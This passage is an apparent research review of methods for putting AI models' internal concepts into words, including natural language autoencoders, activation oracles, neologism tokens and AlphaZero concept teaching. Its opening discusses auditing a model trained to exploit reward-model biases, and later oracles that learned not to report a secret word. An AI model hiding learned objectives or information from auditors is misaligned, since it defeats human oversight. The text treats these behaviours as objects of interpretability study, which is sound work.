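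Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave an AI agent various tools to find the cause of the odd behaviour. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the general concept of reward-model bias. In the descriptions, by contrast, the behaviour appeared as an instance of "known reward model biases" or similar. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with access to these descriptions found the cause in 12–15% of runs without seeing the training data. Agents without them succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

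The concept had a plain English name, but the sparse autoencoder's dictionary missed it. The autoencoder had trained only on generic text, in which the concept would have been rare. A researcher with only the features might have concluded that the model had no general concept, or that a feature covering some of the biases represented an unfamiliar category.

However, the descriptions may not have come entirely from the activations. The verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model, so it had been trained on the same invented documents. It could have detected chocolate in the activation and supplied the rest from that training. The choice of layer also mattered, since an autoencoder trained on a later layer often described specific biases but never the general concept.

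### Activation oracles and other methods

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "Is this person angry?" It learns from examples whose answers researchers already know. It is convenient for checking a specific hypothesis but less suitable for discovering concepts, because someone has to think of the question first. The question can also lead the oracle toward a particular answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, small changes in wording shifted the scores by up to 10%.

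Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, list vague answers and invented details as further problems. Oracles are also hard to evaluate because they may reconstruct the original text from the activation and answer from that, without reporting anything about the model's own state. The same objection applies to natural language autoencoders. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) answers it with an experiment on three versions of a model that had learned to hint at different secret words. The same verbaliser gave a different answer for each version when the text was identical, so it must have picked up something from the activations beyond the text.

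An oracle's failure to name a concept doesn't show that English has no word for it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) also used models with secret words, such as "moon". In one setting, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, while oracles trained on a model with the same secret word named it 35% of the time. Probes could still find the word in the latter oracles' own activations, so their training had apparently taught them not to report it.

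The logit lens, which lists the tokens that an activation favours, needs no training but can't produce a phrase. In Denamganaï's test of telling true accounts from altered ones, a reader scored 19% with an oracle's answers, at most 7% with the logit lens, and 92–100% with the conversation itself. The true accounts were stated in English, so the limits of English can't explain why all these methods fall so far short of the conversation.

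### Isolating what English leaves out

To show that English can't express something in an activation, researchers would need to separate the limits of the language from those of the verbaliser, the reconstructor and the length of the text. They could start with a direction that recurs in new texts and that the model demonstrably uses, and give it its own score. For a direction d of length one, this is

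FVE_d = 1 − (average of (d · h − d · ĥ)²) / (average of (d · h − d · h̄)²)

where ĥ is the reconstruction. If a description leaves out a concept that accounts for 0.5% of the variance, this score falls from 1 to 0, while the overall FVE barely moves.

The next step is to train two autoencoders with the same models, data and number of tokens. One may use any string of tokens that its reconstructor can decode, while the other has to write English. A separate model paraphrases the English descriptions, and a reconstructor that never trained with the verbaliser reconstructs the activations from the paraphrases, so a private code is unlikely to survive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used paraphrases and Dingeto used an independent reconstructor, but neither study measures how much more an unrestricted code could convey about a particular concept than English.

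Suppose the candidate direction scores 0.80 with the free code and 0.30 with English. The gap of 0.50 might come from the difficulty of training on readable text, so the researchers also need to test directions that account for as much variance but have good English names. If "anger" scores 0.80 with the free code and 0.75 with English, the candidate's gap is much larger than training difficulty would explain. If "anger" also drops to 0.30 with English, the candidate's low score reflects a weak verbaliser rather than a missing word.

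The researchers should then repeat the comparison with longer texts, say 50, 500 and 5,000 tokens. If the English score for the candidate catches up at 5,000 tokens, the concept needs a long description. If it levels off at 0.30, the verbaliser may still be producing poor descriptions, so people who have studied many examples should write descriptions too. If their descriptions score no higher, the researchers should add one new token with a trained meaning to the text to test whether a single new word could close the gap.

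## Giving a model's concept a new word

A token with a trained meaning works as a new word that a model can read. Hewitt and colleagues proposed such tokens in a 2025 position paper from Google DeepMind. They argue that people need new words, or neologisms, to find out what models have learned and to tell models exactly what they want. In later experiments, the tokens controlled models well, but models often described the tokens' meanings badly, even when English had an obvious phrase for them.

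### The case for new words

Hewitt and colleagues assume that people and machines have different concepts. They think some concepts belong only to people and some only to machines, and they expect even those that seem shared to differ on close inspection. Their example of a machine-only concept is from a 2016 game against Lee Sedol, in which the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move. The program may have recognised a general pattern that human players still haven't identified. Top chess players have since learned some concepts from AlphaZero, a related program.

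A new word also needs a useful level of detail. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one person's table would almost never apply again, while a listener learns very little from "thing" because it applies to so much. Hewitt and colleagues think research on AI can fail in the same two ways, by tracing every calculation in a network or by recording only its inputs and outputs.

They also hope that new words will keep researchers from seeing what they expect to see. In 2017, OpenAI found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". A name like "sentiment_M", with M for machine, would remind people that the unit may not match what they mean by sentiment. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter condition, that a new term is useful where existing concepts leave an important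 distinction unresolved. By that standard, "sentiment_M" is useful only once someone can identify texts whose sentiment_M differs from their sentiment.

### Objections to the argument

Hewitt and colleagues argue that superhuman systems will widen the gap between human and machine concepts, because such systems can do things that people don't yet know how to do. They are answering the objection that the gap will close as models grow. Their argument is more convincing for Go than for psychology, which language models learn from human writing.

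Another objection is that existing words are enough because people can combine them into longer descriptions. Hewitt and colleagues think such descriptions would be too clumsy, like having to describe a house every time you mention one. A speaker without the word "house" also couldn't easily form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument for coining words, but it only supports the existence of lexical gaps (concepts that have no single word).

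Hewitt and colleagues point out that biologists have mapped every neural connection in the worm *C. elegans* and still don't really understand the worm. Their example is a reply to researchers who would rather have a complete map of a network's parts than a vocabulary for its concepts. A new name alone doesn't teach anyone the concept, so Hewitt and colleagues suggest choosing concepts just beyond what the learner already understands, as a good teacher would.

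### How neologism learning works

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, first released in October 2025. They made a word for flattering answers, which they write as "~flattery", in four steps.

1. Freeze the model, so that none of its existing weights can change.
2. Add one token to its vocabulary. The token's embedding, the list of numbers that the model looks up for it, starts as a copy of the embedding of an ordinary word.
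3. Collect pairs of answers to the same question, one that flatters the user and one that doesn't, and add "Give me a ~flattery answer" to the question.
4. Adjust only the new embedding, so that the flattering answer becomes more probable and the other one less so.

Let C be the change in the log probability of the chosen answer since training began, and R the change for the rejected one. Training then makes this loss small:

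loss = −log σ(β(C − R)) − log σ(βC)

The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, 0.2 in the position paper. At the start, C and R are both 0, so the loss is 2 log 2, or about 1.39. If C rises to 10 and R falls to −5, the loss is about 0.05 + 0.13 = 0.18.

The second term prevents a failure the researchers saw early on, when both answers became less probable and the model's text became incoherent. With C = −10 and R = −25, the difference is still 15 and the first term is still 0.05. But the second term is now 2.13, so the total loss is higher than at the start.

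The researchers trained on 700 questions, sampling answers to each three times, and tested on another 100. Training changes only the new word's embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before when that word isn't in the prompt.

They measured success by the share of the gap between the model's ordinary answers and the training answers that the new word closes. For example, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for "~singlesentence" averaged 1.2. With the new word, Gemma's answers averaged 1.9, so the share is

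(42.9 − 1.9) / (42.9 − 1.2) = 41 / 41.7 ≈ 98%

### Asking the model what the word means

The training data doesn't explain the new word, but researchers can still ask Gemma about it. Hewitt and colleagues call its answer a self-verbalisation. They asked Gemma for synonyms and also asked it 12 questions, such as what "~wrong" responses are like. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, then condensed the replies into one instruction.

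Such an account could be made up, so the researchers check it with plug-in evaluation. They replace the new word in the prompt with the description or synonym and measure whether Gemma behaves the same way. The table shows what share of the gap each one closed.

| Concept | New word | Long description | Most common synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
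| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Heavy use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

The row for "like" is the most useful for judging claims about missing words. The researchers had produced the training answers by telling a model to "use the word 'like' as much as possible", an instruction anyone can understand, but Gemma's own description closed only 32% of the gap. The description mentioned a solitary, slightly awkward tone and short, simple sentences, and listed "like" as one of several informal fillers. Even 32% may overstate how well Gemma described the concept, because its replies to the questions were full of "like", and the researchers suspect that Gemini detected the habit there.

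A model may be unable to describe a concept even when English has a phrase for it. All seven concepts in the table were easy to state in advance, as were five others from an existing benchmark, such as references to islands. The failures must therefore come from the training, the model or the questions. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, acknowledges that nobody yet knows under what conditions self-verbalisation works.

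The token's starting point probably explains some of the bad synonyms. The embedding for "~wrong" started as a copy of the one for "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "small", "tiny", "little", "mini" and "micro". For "~like", Gemma gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". A researcher who took these synonyms at face value might conclude that the model has a concept linking loneliness with verbal tics. Training the same token from several different starting words would show which synonyms appear regardless of the starting word.

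A high score can also be misleading. The description of "~wrong" closed 127% of the gap, but it was an instruction to answer with a random word or string of characters, to misspell things or to refuse. The training answers came from an instruction to be factually wrong or fatally flawed. A judge will mark both "banana" and a confident but mistaken date as wrong, although they fail in different ways. Scores above 100% also inflate the average for long descriptions, which drops from 83% to 78% if those scores are capped at 100%.

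### The "lack" case

The token for single-sentence answers produced the oddest result. When the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms, it described the new word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and included "lack" in its list. They first took this for a failure, but then tried asking for "a lack answer". Gemma's recipe for tiramisu ended "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat.", and the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to a single sentence.

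The word also worked on models that had never seen the token. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the recipe in four sentences and 20 words. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* reports that GPT-5's answers shrank from 29 sentences to 5.5.

Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that people see as unrelated but that causes similar behaviour in machines. Another is "unrivaled", which closed 25% of the gap for flattery.

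These words are weak evidence of concepts that people don't have. GPT-5 sometimes mentioned "laconic" in its answers, so it may have read "lack" as a misspelling of that word. People might also guess that "a lack answer" leaves things out. Researchers could test whether the synonym is machine-only by asking people to write "lack answers" and counting the sentences.

*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* argues that "lack" describes the token better than "single-sentence" does, because explicitly asking Gemma for a single sentence doesn't make it as terse as the token does. If so, the researchers' label left out a property of the training answers, but English already has a word for that property, "terse". As with anger deflection, the first label was wrong and a better one was available.

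### Answers that a stronger model finds more probable

One concept in these experiments has no obvious description that a person could use. Hewitt and colleagues trained the word "~likely" on answers that are more probable under Gemini than a reference answer. Each answer's log probability per byte (roughly, per letter) had to be at least 0.03 higher than the reference's. If both answers are 500 bytes long, that makes the first at least e¹⁵, or about three million, times as probable.

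The researchers trained "~likely" together with "~short" and "~numerical", a word for answers with more numbers in them, and compared the new words with prompts that contained five examples. The examples worked better for short answers and about equally well for numerical ones. The new word for likely answers produced them 67% of the time, compared with 28% for the examples. When the request combined all three concepts, 67% of the answers were likely with the new words and 24% with the examples.

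Much of this success may be due to the answers being short. When the researchers asked only for a "~short" answer, 72% of the answers also counted as likely, more than when they asked for a "~likely" one. And 63% of the answers to "~likely" alone were short. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the model doesn't just shorten its answers, since only 4% were short when they asked for an answer that was both numerical and likely. But only 24% of the answers to that combined request counted as likely.

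The same data also contain better evidence for their view. With "~numerical" alone, 10% of answers were likely, so adding "~likely" more than doubled the share without making the answers any shorter. So the token seems to convey something besides length, though less than the headline figure of 67% suggests.

"An answer that Gemini finds more probable" defines "~likely" exactly, but it would hardly help a person recognise such answers. The paper reports no self-verbalisation for "~likely", so nobody has tested whether a better description exists. Researchers could show people pairs of answers of equal length and ask which one Gemini gives a higher probability, first with only the definition, then with Gemma's description, and then with many examples. If only the examples helped, people would have to learn the concept from examples, though it would not be a psychological concept.

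### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) tried the method on Mistral 7B. They trained two new words, "~short" for answers under 50 words and "~kidmode" for answers that suit schoolchildren. They compared these with plain English instructions and with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small tables of numbers added to the model's layers.

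| Method | Gap closed for "~short" | Gap closed for "~kidmode" |
|---|---|---|
| English instruction | 94.8% | 85.7% |
| New word | 95.5% | 69.2% |
| Fine-tuning | −16.5% | 60.3% |
| Both new words together | 84.5% | 23.4% |

Learning the new word meant training 4,096 numbers, compared with about 3.4 million for fine-tuning. But the comparison is unfair to fine-tuning, because Park and colleagues reused the new words' settings for it without looking for better ones. The fine-tuned model sometimes repeated itself until it hit the length limit, which distorted its average for short answers. Measured by its median answer, it closed 86.9% of the gap.

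The English instruction did about as well as the new word for short answers and clearly better for childlike ones. Training a new word may add little where English already has a good phrase.

When Park and colleagues asked a model what "~kidmode" answers were, it sometimes made up words, including "poornessily" and "mutexpoitary". English can already express the concept as "suitable for children", and the model itself defined "poornessily" as making things simple, so these words don't show that it held a concept English lacks. Park and colleagues suspect that they were failed attempts to produce "~kidmode", a token the model had been trained to read but never to write.

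### A word or a compressed prompt

Neologism learning adapts an older technique called prompt tuning, described in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021). In prompt tuning, researchers train a few artificial tokens, known as a soft prompt, and place them before every input to improve a model's performance on one task. A sceptic can therefore argue that "~flattery" only abbreviates an instruction to flatter people and doesn't name a new concept.

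Hewitt and colleagues reply that people can use a neologism in ordinary sentences, negating it or combining it with other words. Their later experiments tested this, with mixed results. Tokens trained with only one form of request closed 101% of the gap for that request, 75% across several wordings and 52% when a request contained two new words. Training with 16 templates, some of them negated, raised the last two figures to 96% and 76%. More varied training can therefore make a token that behaved rather like a switch behave more like a word.

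Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026), in *Skill Neologisms*, found a similar pattern with simple operations on digits, such as shifting each digit one place to the right. They trained a group of 20 tokens for each new operation. When the training examples used the shift only by itself, the model got 46% of answers right on combinations that included an operation left out of the training. When the examples included combinations of up to three operations, it got 72% right. Accuracy on such combinations fell when the group was much longer than 20 tokens, perhaps because the numbers in the extra tokens let the model memorise the training examples.

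Berthon and colleagues also separately trained a token for each of two kinds of argument, modus ponens and statistical syllogism, on Llama 3.2 3B. The model could then use both in one text, although it had never been trained on them together. With prompt tuning or LoRA, the model learned only the kind of argument it was trained on. These results are good evidence that a trained token can combine with others as words do, but both kinds of argument already had names and definitions.

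A token can work better than every English description without having a meaning that English lacks. Berthon and colleagues gave several models three examples of the logical operation XOR, which outputs 1 when two bits differ. Adding the word "XOR" improved accuracy much more than adding a complete, correct description. Adding "XNOR", a much rarer word that names the opposite operation, didn't help. A familiar word seems to trigger a practised skill that its definition doesn't. A trained token could outperform an accurate description for the same reason.

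Attempts to translate soft prompts back into English have had similar results. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) notes that replacing each artificial token with the nearest real word produces gibberish and loses the whole gain in performance. In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) had the model itself describe soft prompts, and found that the descriptions became more accurate as the prompts got better at their tasks. A bad description may therefore just mean that the tokens need more training.

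Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a separate model to translate soft prompts into English. On a scale from 0 to 1 for overlap with the expected answer, the soft prompts averaged about 0.7 and their translations 0.22, or 32% as much. The original instructions, written by people, also scored only about 0.2, so the gap is not clear evidence of a large loss in translation. Training may have given the soft prompts useful methods that the instructions left out. It may also have fitted them to the wording of the expected answers, which would raise the score without any new concept.

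### Starting from the model's own judgements

Researchers can train a new token for almost any behaviour they can collect examples of, such as overusing the word "like". A token that works shows that the frozen model can produce the behaviour, but not that the model already grouped those examples together. To name a concept the model already has, researchers have to draw the examples from the model's own judgements.

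In one small attempt described in the position paper, Hewitt and colleagues had a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model write seven answers to each of 50 questions and rate them from 1 to 5. They then trained a new word, "good_M", on its highest-rated and lowest-rated answers. A request for an "extremely good_M" tiramisu recipe produced rich, effusive language. A request for an "extremely not good_M" one produced a refusal on safety grounds, and Gemma's lowest-rated answers were often refusals. The average ratings of new answers differed only modestly, at 3.8 and 3.2, partly because Gemma gives almost everything a 4. The new word lets people ask for answers that Gemma would rate highly, but they still have to work out what those answers have in common.

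None of these studies trained a token on a psychological pattern found inside a model. Anger deflection would be a good first test. Researchers could have a model write many replies for characters who have been wronged, then pair the replies that activate the deflection direction most with those that activate it least. After training a token on these pairs, they could replace the token with "showing no anger when anger would be normal" and measure how strongly the new replies activate the direction. Ordinary anger could serve as a control, as in the proposed comparison of two autoencoders.

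## Teaching people a concept found inside a machine

Someone who reads a trained token in a prompt still has to learn which cases it covers. Researchers have tried to teach some of the world's best chess players concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They taught these concepts using only examples, without any words for them.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

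AlphaZero has two parts. For any position, a neural network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. A search procedure then uses these estimates to explore possible sequences of moves before the program picks a move.

AlphaZero learned chess without human games, so its concepts could have been completely unlike ours. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, checked this by using probes to look for human chess concepts, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They trained the probes on positions from human games and ran them at every layer and at many points in AlphaZero's training. The probes detected many of these concepts much more accurately from the trained network than from the raw position or from a network with random weights. AlphaZero's evaluations also implied piece values close to those beginners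 learn.

But most probes stopped improving about halfway through the network. The later layers were therefore computing either which move to play or something that wasn't on the researchers' list. When McGrath and colleagues broke the activations down into recurring patterns without using labels, they couldn't explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

### Knowledge that only machines have

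In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched those later layers for unfamiliar concepts. They write H for what humans know and M for what machines know, so M − H is what only machines know. They place AlphaGo's 37th move in M − H, and they think most interpretability research has covered only the overlap between M and H.

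They define a concept as "a unit of knowledge" that helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant to it. For example, someone who has learned the concept of a beak can use it to find the beak on an unfamiliar bird.

Their definition of M − H also includes new connections between familiar concepts, so a concept can count as machine-only even if chess players have a word for each of its parts. Calling a concept machine-only is a much weaker claim than saying that no description could convey it.

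### From a choice of moves to a vector

Schut and colleagues began with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. An idea that AlphaZero learned so late in training was unlikely to be a basic one. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that it considered and rejected. They then looked for a direction v along which the chosen line scored higher at every move:

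minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every move t up to T

Here z⁺(t) is the activation after t moves of the chosen line, z⁻(t) is the activation after t moves of a rejected one, and T is the length of the line. The norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Minimising it pushes most entries to zero, which is how the researchers try to leave out irrelevant information. As written, the conditions also allow v to be all zeros, so in practice the chosen line has to score higher than the rejected one by some minimum margin.

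Suppose the margin is 1 and each activation has two numbers. The chosen line's activation minus the rejected line's is (2, 1) after the first move and (2, −1) after the second. The smallest v that meets the margin is (0.5, 0), which gives a difference of exactly 1 both times. It gives the second number zero weight, since that number was higher in the chosen line after one move and lower after the other.

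AlphaZero sometimes chooses a line to avoid something, such as losing a piece. For those cases, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also added conditions from rejected lines that branched off a few moves later, so that an accidental pattern would be less likely to satisfy every condition.

To decide which layers to search, the researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network. They then computed the rank of each set of activations, which is the number of independent directions in the set. For example, the activations (1, 0) and (2, 0) have a rank of 1, and adding (0, 1) raises it to 2. At layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters' games, out of a possible 16,384. The raw positions had almost the same rank (728 and 730), so the network produced the difference.

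Schut and colleagues use rank as an informal proxy for the number of concepts, but the 412 extra directions at layer 19 are not 412 new concepts. They may appear only because AlphaZero reaches kinds of positions that grandmasters rarely play but would understand at once.

### Filters for teachability and novelty

This method produces many vectors, including some for well-known ideas and some that apply to only one position. To remove the useless ones, Schut and colleagues tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from examples. These examples, called prototypes, were positions where the concept's vector separated AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. They used a version that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes, trained it to imitate the final version on some of them, and tested it on the rest.

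This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. For the concepts the researchers plotted, the student learned as much from 50 passes through a small set of prototypes as from 10,000 to 250,000 steps of AlphaZero's normal training.

As a control, the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and these students learned the concepts more slowly. But the students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than the control students did. Training on prototypes therefore taught some general chess skill as well as the particular concept, which matters for interpreting the human results.

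A teachable concept can still be one that every chess player knows, so the researchers also gave each vector a novelty score. They computed a set of basic directions from human games and another from AlphaZero's games, and tried to rebuild the vector from k directions in each set:

novelty = ‖v − v_H‖² − ‖v − v_M‖²

Here v_H is the best reconstruction of v from the human directions and v_M is the best from AlphaZero's. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), k is 1, the human direction is (1, 0) and AlphaZero's is (0, 1). The human reconstruction is (0.6, 0), with an error of 0.8² = 0.64. AlphaZero's is (0, 0.8), with an error of 0.6² = 0.36, so the novelty score is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. The researchers kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions did better for every value of k they tried. This removed a further 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would pass both filters.

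The novelty score has two weaknesses. The vectors came from AlphaZero's games, which gives AlphaZero's directions an advantage. Scoring well-known concepts extracted from the same games would show how large this advantage is. The score also measures what grandmasters play, and they may understand ideas that they rarely use in games.

### Four grandmasters

The pupils were four grandmasters who all hold or have held a world championship title. Each first solved puzzles by finding the best move in a position, with four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, including the moves it predicted would come next. Finally, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never named the concepts or said which ones the puzzles illustrated.

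| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |

The journal article gives the last score as 7 of 15, but its reported gain of 6 percentage points fits 7 of 16. Altogether, the players went from 13 correct answers to 24.

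One grandmaster's score rose from zero to two out of four puzzles on a concept that involves unusual preparations for a sacrifice. In one of these puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward, which tempts Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreats to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, but without the pawn move White would be losing.

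In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice near its own king. The grandmaster called the queen move "useful" but the pawn advance "not natural". Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical tricks against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term goals. They admit that it may not be clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common.

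After the lesson, the players' scores stayed the same on three of the 13 concepts and fell on two. The researchers suggest that some puzzles may have been harder than others, some concepts may be harder to teach, and the players may have overthought some positions. These results don't show that people can't learn these concepts, because each player had only four examples per concept and limited time to study them.

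### Did the players learn the concepts?

The players solved different puzzles before and after the lesson, so some of the gains could be luck. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two rounds at random, which prevents a systematic bias, but chance can still have a large effect with so few puzzles. Suppose a player can already solve two of a concept's eight puzzles. A random split puts both in the second round 21% of the time (15 of 70 possible splits), and the player's score then rises from zero to two without any learning. For the player who went from zero to five of 12, the same calculation gives about 2%, so luck is a much less convincing explanation for that gain.

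Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain highly significant. But if scores rose on eight concepts and fell on two, always by whole puzzles, an average gain of 0.85 implies a standard error of at least 0.32. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 11% of the time, so the evidence for learning is suggestive but not strong. In the abstract of their preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), they wrote that people could successfully learn from AlphaZero's knowledge and called this "an important first milestone". In the abstract of the journal article, they also write that such teaching is possible at the highest human level, but in the article itself they call the result only a proof of concept because so few players took part. An abstract on the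 website of Schut's group at Oxford describes a "preliminary human study".

The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might guess that the answer to the next puzzle is also a strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that top players are probably less susceptible than weaker ones because they search for non-obvious ideas anyway. That is reasonable, but the players could still have learned something general about AlphaZero's style, such as that it gives less weight to material than people do. The programs trained on prototypes also seem to have gained general skill. Testing each grandmaster on puzzles for a concept they hadn't studied would have separated learning the concept from general learning.

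Researchers have used better controls with ordinary chess concepts. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), learners practised two basic tactics, forks and pins, with recommended moves and either useful explanations, placebo explanations or no explanations. A similar study of AlphaZero's concepts could show one group prototypes of a single concept and another group equally difficult positions with no concept in common.

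The grandmaster study counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. But a player who disagrees with one version of AlphaZero is not always wrong. McGrath and colleagues compared four separately trained versions and found that two gave one reply in a popular opening a probability of about 90%, while the other two gave it less than 8%. Human experts consider that reply and its main rival about equally good. Schut and colleagues could reduce this problem by ignoring lines that AlphaZero rated about equally. They also note that people play against opponents who get tired and run short of time, so a player may have good reasons to choose a different move.

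Even if the players learned exactly what AlphaZero's vectors represent, the concepts may not be new. A post on the chess site Lichess, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, argues that people often know the relevant idea but miss a critical move several steps later. In the bishop puzzle, the players certainly knew about provoking a pawn and sacrificing a queen. They may have missed AlphaZero's move because they couldn't calculate the whole line.

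Schut and colleagues reply that an idea related to familiar ones can still be new, because it applies them to particular arrangements of pieces. They add that any English description will make a concept sound familiar, since it has to use existing words. That is true, but people could defend any supposed discovery this way, even if the idea was old. A more convincing test would give one group of players the researchers' written description and another group the examples. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that models can now explain their reasoning in English, so a third group could read explanations written by a model.

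It is also unclear how widely these concepts apply. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) notes that the study used only standard chess positions. A different chess network plays standard chess at grandmaster level but falls to near-amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting places. AlphaZero's concepts might also depend on familiar arrangements.

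### Machine strategies that people pass on

Few researchers have used superhuman game programs to teach people, according to *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026). But Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, ran a larger experiment with a control group and a simpler game. Their 1,155 participants chose ten moves through a network of points, and each move won or lost points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach moves worth 400 points each. A machine found this strategy in under five minutes, but only one of the 600 people in the human-only groups discovered it.

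Each group had five generations of eight players, and in half the groups, three players in the first generation were machines. Later players picked a player from the previous generation, watched that player's moves and copied them, but received no description of the strategy. In nine of the 15 groups that started with machines, people in every later generation used the machine's strategy. In the other six, it died out.

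This is much better evidence that people can learn a machine's strategy from examples alone than the grandmaster study was. But the strategy isn't a concept without words, since "accept early losses to reach bigger gains" describes it well. When Brinkmann and colleagues asked players in the groups that started with machines to write down their approach, about 30–50% in each generation mentioned accepting losses. Some of the others may have used the strategy without mentioning it.

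Professional Go players have also been learning from machines for years. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This dependence was stronger after AlphaGo's victory in 2016, and closer to the level in a strong Go program's games. Players hadn't simply copied the program's surface habits, such as how far to play from the previous move. But the rise began around 2008, well before AlphaGo, and the study compares periods rather than players with and without access to AI, so it can't show how much players learned from machines.

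### New mathematics in existing language

In 2026, AI systems made mathematical discoveries that are easier to state than AlphaZero's concepts. Zvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that one of OpenAI's models constructed a non-sofic group, an algebraic object whose existence had been a central open question. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, calls it "simple, easy-to-describe". Mathematicians can define the new construction in terms they already had.

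People can state a result without understanding it. Quanta Magazine describes another object found by AI, which an influential 1996 paper had said could not exist. A formal proof shows the result is correct, but one mathematician said the effort to digest the original argument had "just begun". AlphaZero may present the opposite problem, because a player can learn to find some of its moves even though nobody can define the concept behind them.

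People can also miss a discovery when they have all the concepts they need. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggests that experts had made little progress on a conjecture that the AI showed was false because they believed it was true. Similarly, a grandmaster might reject a pawn sacrifice near the king because such sacrifices are usually bad, and never calculate far enough to see that this one works.

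### From chess to psychology

In chess, agreeing with AlphaZero is a reasonable measure of success because AlphaZero plays better than any person, and anyone who doubts one of its moves can play out the position and see who wins. There is no similar test of whether a language model is right to group Cameron's reply with some passages and not with others. Readers who learn to sort passages as the model does may therefore also learn its mistakes.

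Visible scores also help good ideas spread. In the experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues, 87% of the later players copied the highest-scoring candidate, usually without needing to know why the strategy worked. People learning to recognise anger deflection have no such score to use in choosing whom to copy. They also can't see the reasons for the model's sorting, whereas the grandmasters could see which moves AlphaZero predicted would follow.

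The novelty filter would also be hard to adapt to language models. AlphaZero learned without human games, so researchers could compare its games with human ones. A language model learns from human writing, so its text isn't independent of ours. A direction that fits the model's text better than human text might reflect only the model's style.

The teaching method is easier to adapt. People could sort a set of new passages, study examples the model has sorted, and then sort a second new set. Half of them should get the two sets in the opposite order, so that a difference in difficulty doesn't look like learning. One comparison group should study passages sorted along an unrelated direction, and another should read only the best short description of the concept. If the people who studied the model's examples improve more than both comparison groups, they have learned something about the model's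 grouping that the description left out.

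## Distinctions that models learn from human behaviour

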